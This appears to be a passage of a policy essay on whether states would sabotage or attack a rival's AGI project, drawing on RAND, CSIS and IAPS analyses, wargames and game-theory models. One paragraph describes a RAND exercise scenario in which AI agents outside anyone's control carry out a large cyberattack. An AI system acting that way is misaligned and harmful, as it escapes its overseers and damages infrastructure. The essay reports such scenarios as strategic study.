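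After analysing three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. Before taking the risk, a leader would have to believe both that the country would otherwise suffer a decisive and permanent loss of power to an enemy bent on destroying it, and that force would prevent this without starting a general war. War is less likely if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because states that fall behind can hope to catch up.

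The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding that states are more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a government that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do. It may also have better weapons and defences, which would make an attack more likely to work and less damaging to the attacker.

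In a made-up example, a state without AGI might put *p* at 20 per cent, *L* at 100, *e* at 80 per cent and *C* at 10. An attack would then prevent 16 units of expected loss at a cost of 10. A state with AGI might put *L* at only 40, because a rival that caught up would only be its equal. But if it puts *p* and *e* at 90 per cent and *C* at 5, an attack would prevent about 32 units of expected loss at a cost of 5. The state with AGI would therefore have a stronger case for attacking, even though it has less to lose.

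The leader with the six-month warning is in the first position, where Burdette and Demelash think an attack is less likely. But a government that foresees how a monopolist might behave has another reason to prevent the monopoly. RAND's earlier paper on geopolitical risks also raises the question of how leaders would respond if their own new dominance were challenged.

Burdette and Demelash's estimate of a low risk of war is compatible with a lot of sabotage. If governments constantly broke into each other's AI projects but never bombed one, that would fit both their prediction and much of what Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

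### Why leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that conflict requires both that the AI race give leaders a motive to use force and that deterrence fail. He thinks analysts often concentrate on the motive, although hostile leaders have always been common and wars between states fairly rare. Leaders tend to avoid risks they know are large, so he expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, and small attacks that look safe and are easy to hide to be harder to deter.

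Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI progress matter more for stability than the actual pace. He doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s, and he expects major economies and armed forces to need more than a few years to adopt it widely. The evidence from Anthropic this autumn makes his AGI forecast less convincing, but his argument about beliefs doesn't depend on that forecast.

China might also have no interest in attacking. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. An attack could then destroy research that Chinese spies hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Holding back for these reasons would not show a bias toward delay.

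Because beliefs matter so much, Mueller advises the American government not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that the government has little influence on those beliefs compared with companies that make large claims to attract investors. Import AI describes a dilemma for anyone who briefs officials. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but it could also make them more willing to attack. Keeping quiet seems a poor solution, since a leader who first hears of the danger six months before AGI has no time to check it.

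### What does a one-in-four chance of MAIM mean?

Oscar Delaney of IAPS has put numbers on the MAIM argument. He imagines the United States moving towards superintelligence alone and divides the argument into three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Communist Party falls or China stops being a great power. Delaney puts this at about 70 per cent.
2. If so, China attacks the American effort and delays it by at least six months. Delaney puts this at about 60 per cent.
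3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney puts this at about 60 per cent too.

Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. The same numbers also give the probabilities of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay the American effort by six months | 28% |
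| China delays the effort, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays the effort, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Delaney thinks China would more likely than not attack if it feared for its survival, so he is not predicting that it would probably wait. The 28 per cent also includes attacks that fail. His main doubt about the second premise is that leaders may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin an attack even if the strategic logic is strong, which is close to predicting a bias toward delay. He thinks they would find it easier if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

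The second premise covers a wide range of attacks. Delaney lists cyberattacks first, then sabotage by hired criminals, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and finally nuclear attacks. He thinks the later ones are much less likely, so the earlier ones presumably account for most of his 60 per cent estimate.

Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But by his own definition, that delay has already happened if the second premise is true, and that premise has a probability of 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is better read as the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States then gives up. It also leaves out the cases in which deterrence works best. If the United States held back because it expected sabotage, China would not need to attack, and the second premise would be false.

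The 17 per cent outcome is the most dangerous, because China would already have done serious damage and the United States would still be racing. China would then have to stop or use a more violent method. If Chinese leaders expected that choice, they would have more reason to hold back, so the probabilities of the second and third premises affect each other.

### What happens in exercises?

Predictions like these rely on theory and judgement, but in exercises experienced people at least have to make a decision. RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises last two hours, with 10 to 16 participants and two turns.

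Predd and colleagues ran their Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, participants read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked the government for help. Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible and how much time they had to respond.

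Participants who believed in a first-mover advantage gave more aggressive advice. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Participants who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. This supports Mueller, because participants who received the same briefing gave different advice depending on what they believed AGI would do.

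*Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a second scenario, which began with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. In the second turn they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. A government whose AI project broke down after covert sabotage might also struggle to identify the attacker, and could retaliate against the wrong country.

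The results are more warlike in Intelligence Rising, a game in which usually four teams play the American and Chinese governments and other important actors in the AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that teams often reached such AI at about the same time, so an attack to prevent a monopoly would often have been unnecessary.

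The most careful test is *Algorithmic Stability*, a 2023 experiment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. It concerned AI in military and intelligence work rather than AGI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led a fictional nuclear power, Green State, in a crisis with its nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups, and only one group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and decision-making.

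Purple's scripted moves escalated over three rounds, from a territorial dispute to widespread conventional strikes. In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24, including diplomatic and economic ones. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful the responses were on average. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's military networks they wanted to attack or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

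The groups did differ significantly in the third round, when players who did not know about Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. These players hoped that hitting harder would make up for their poorer intelligence and end the fighting sooner. In the first round, they had emphasized diplomacy more, to reduce the uncertainty. This may mean that not knowing about a rival's AI encourages diplomacy in peacetime and more aggressive attacks in wartime. If so, the leader with the six-month warning, who is still at peace, would be more likely to wait.

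But an experiment with 29 people could easily miss a moderate effect, so the lack of other differences doesn't show that knowledge of a rival's AI is unimportant. The one significant difference could also be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. CSIS says it needs more observations and more players from outside the United States.

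### What role-play cannot show

We cannot learn from any of these exercises whether a real leader would keep postponing an attack. In a two-hour game, the facilitator asks for a recommendation and then moves the story on, so players cannot keep asking for another month. In the CSIS game, Purple escalated whatever the players did, so they could never benefit from waiting. Players also know that nobody will die because of their choice and that they won't have to face voters afterwards.

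Girven writes in RAND's newsletter on AGI that its exercises are meant to help governments prepare by identifying which decisions and capabilities a crisis might require. RAND does not present them as forecasts. They are useful for preparation and for finding out which beliefs lead people to recommend force, but much less useful for estimating how often leaders would use force.

In a better test of delay, players would first write down what evidence would justify an attack. They would then play many short turns, in each of which they could attack or wait for another report, with a hidden chance that attacking would stop being possible. Although this would still be a game, the organisers could see whether players attacked when they received the evidence they had specified or kept waiting.

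The exercise Stokes proposes would be a good opportunity to try this. His CNAS report makes nine recommendations, none of which is to bomb a data centre. Besides the exercise, they include diplomatic channels with China, better tracking of the inputs to AGI, and programmes to cushion its effects on society.

The press coverage of strikes drew on an online event where Stokes urged agencies to work out what intelligence would justify action. He was recommending preparation, not predicting that a president would attack. Such preparation could reduce any bias toward delay, because a president who had agreed in advance on what counts as enough evidence would find it harder to keep asking for more. But Chinese officials can also read this coverage, and they may take American preparations as a reason to hide their project.

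### Why expected delay weakens a threat

A threat to sabotage an AI project deters a rival only if the rival thinks it will probably happen. Suppose that finishing the project is worth 100 to the rival, and that being sabotaged would leave it 25 worse off than giving up now. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the rival should continue when

100 × (1 − *s*) > 25 × *s*

which is true whenever *s* is below 80 per cent. Even if sabotage were certain to work once ordered, a rival that saw an even chance of the leader postponing it for too long would carry on.

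The threat is weaker still if sabotage would leave the rival no worse off than halting. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who say that a state that halts its project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is sabotaged, because it loses the project either way. In the example, the 25 would become zero, and the rival should continue unless sabotage was certain to stop it. To deter a rival that expects delay, a leader would have to threaten something worse than sabotage. If failure would leave the rival 300 worse off, a 25 per cent chance of that would be enough. But a threat that severe could mean war, which is why leaders delay.

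Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if the rival keeps going. The rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. If it refused to negotiate and ignored milder sabotage, other governments would have better evidence of its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but it makes MAIM a way of slowing a rival and learning about it. Their larger claim, that no state would race regardless of the consequences when facing such a response, still depends on the rival expecting that response.

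If a rival expects a government to wait, it has less reason to hide its work, disperse its chips or strike first. Mueller points out that leaders choose between attacking and living with the present situation, so reassurance, like threats, can prevent an attack. But a government's reputation for patience might also make its rival bolder.

### Advancing in small steps

A rival that expects delay can also move so gradually that no moment seems right for an attack. Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), compared such tactics to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never sees a step clearly worse than the last. Delaney describes an AI version in which the United States slowly adds computing power and enlarges its training runs, so that China never sees a sudden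 jump that would justify intervening.

Suppose each step raises *p* by 3 percentage points. With *L* at 100 and *e* at 0.8, a step adds only 2.4 units to the harm that an attack would prevent. A leader who weighs only the latest step against a war that costs 10 will never find an attack worthwhile. After ten steps, *p* is 30 per cent, and an attack would prevent 24 units of expected loss. A leader who tracked the total would have seen *p* pass the break-even value of 12.5 per cent at the fifth step.

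Small steps therefore work best against a leader who judges each one separately. Intelligence briefings may encourage that habit, because they usually report what has changed since the last briefing. A leader could resist it by asking at every briefing whether the whole project would justify an attack if all the news had arrived at once.

### Does a red line have to be clear?

Governments often try to solve this problem by setting a *red line*, a threshold that a rival must not cross. According to Mueller, an explicit red line can make a threat more credible, but it also shows the rival how far it can safely go. If the line is at 12.5 per cent in the example, the rival can take four steps and stop at 12. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. Delaney similarly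 notes that China has issued many "final warnings" and often not acted on them.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research that AI carries out with full autonomy rather than by assisting people. This is much better than a red line at AGI, which they agree is too vague to influence a rival. The six-month warning uses the term AGI, so the leader cannot tell from it whether the rival is about to cross the line that Hendrycks and Khoja consider most important.

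Delaney argues that even recursion has no clear boundary. Anthropic's models have already helped speed up its research considerably, while people still do some of the most important work. A company could hand that work over to its models one task at a time, and a foreign agency would struggle to tell when people had stopped making real decisions. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that recursion might be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, going from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond.

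Their more important reply is that unclear red lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Delaney's example is Russia, which doesn't know what one of its aircraft or drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. He thinks Russia would be more aggressive if it knew nothing would happen.

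Uncertainty can remove the safe stopping point. Suppose the rival knows only that the leader will attack once *p* passes some level between 5 and 20 per cent, with every level in that range equally likely. Raising *p* to 12 per cent then carries a 47 per cent chance of provoking an attack. But if the rival expects the leader to let *p* rise ten points past any line before acting, the range becomes 15 to 30 per cent, and 12 is safe again. An unclear line still deters a rival that expects delay, but only from 15 per cent rather than 5.

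The examples also involve events that are hard to miss. A country knows when its power grid has failed, and radar can show an aircraft crossing a border. But an AI project can cross an unclear line without any visible sign. The ambiguity that worries the rival also gives a hesitant leader an excuse to wait, because an adviser can always argue that the rival has not quite crossed the line.

### Can sabotage show that a leader is serious?

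A leader could answer these doubts by starting small. Delaney expects China to begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would show the United States where China's limits were and leave time to negotiate before anything worse. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival can learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line. They want governments to set out an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe responses, and to keep discussing it with each other.

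Sabotage is the best reply to the problem of expected delay, because a government that has already sabotaged a project is not waiting for perfect evidence. It gives the leader an option between going to war and waiting another month for reports. The leader can then reserve the most dangerous options for a rival that ignores the sabotage as a warning.

Using sabotage to signal resolve conflicts with keeping it secret, though. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a rival no matter who is responsible. They are right about the expected damage, but sabotage can't show that Beijing is determined if Washington thinks the failure was an accident or blames Moscow. To send a message, the saboteur has to let the victim know who did it and what would make it stop, perhaps through a private channel, which gives up much of the deniability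 that made sabotage attractive.

Sabotage with little downside also does little to show a leader's resolve. Mueller notes that if an attack has almost no downside, a state has little reason not to try it, even when the odds are poor. A leader who would never risk a war might therefore approve a cyberattack, and a rival could reasonably conclude that the leader would go no further. A leader can show real determination only by doing something that an irresolute leader would avoid as too dangerous.

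Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many objections to MAIM are really objections to a race for superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war whether or not anyone had adopted a deterrence policy. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They have a good point, but it doesn't make MAIM's threats more believable.

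### Would both sides end up sabotaging each other?

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though both would do better under mutual cooperation, which would bring the highest economic growth.

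For example, suppose each state gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both commit sabotage. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then gets 1 more from sabotage than from holding back, whatever the other does. Neither state waits in this game, because waiting brings no information and sabotage has no downside large enough to outweigh this gain.

Repeating the game can often make cooperation possible, because each side can punish the other later. With these payoffs, mutual restraint can last if each state thinks there is at least a one in three chance of another round. But if sabotaging a trusting rival also gave a state time to develop a "wonder weapon", raising the payoff from 4 to 10, each state would have to think the chance was at least 78 per cent. The weapon would also make another round less likely, because it might end the contest.

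Root finds that wonder weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes each make the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising and suggests that a long rivalry would not be enough to produce restraint. But cooperation becomes possible when Root adds the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

The simple example shows why such cooperation might still be fragile. Suppose both states lose 2 from these shared dangers unless both hold back. Sabotaging a state that holds back is now worth 2 instead of 4, so a state does better by holding back too, which is worth 3. But a state that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, since it ends up with -1 instead of -2. Both restraint and mutual sabotage are now stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. A reputation for patience would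 then help keep the peace.

RAND has also published a model in which states choose whether to speed up their AGI development, weighing the benefits of being first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war. Models like these are useful for working out which assumptions lead to restraint, but they are not evidence of what payoffs real leaders believe they face.

### Preparing to live with a rival's AGI

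The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's related strategy, AGI Rideout, draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

In the example's terms, making the American AI industry more resilient lowers *e* for anyone who attacks it, and learning to counter AI-enabled forces lowers *L* for American leaders facing a rival's AGI. With the values used for al-Kibar, an attack stops being worthwhile once *L* falls below about 42. A leader who had reduced the loss that far would have no reason to attack, so a rival would have no harmful delay to exploit. Preparations might reduce *L* by that much if AGI brought new weapons over several years, but probably not if it soon led to a decisive advantage.

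Rideout and MAIM lead to opposite advice about data centres. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, so that an attacker has less to gain. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM might prefer weaker computer security and remote sites that others could sabotage with little loss of life. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, because they think an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic.

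If leaders usually wait, a state that deliberately leaves its AI project vulnerable loses more than it gains. The project would be easier to steal from, and the state's rival would still not expect to be attacked. But hardening the project has a drawback too, because a nervous rival would see that its chance to attack is closing. Mueller accepts that no state can get the full benefits of both protection and reassuring vulnerability. He favours starting with measures that threaten nobody, such as backup capacity and better ways to identify who carried out a covert attack. These would help a government that planned to wait, and would give its rival less reason to strike in the meantime.
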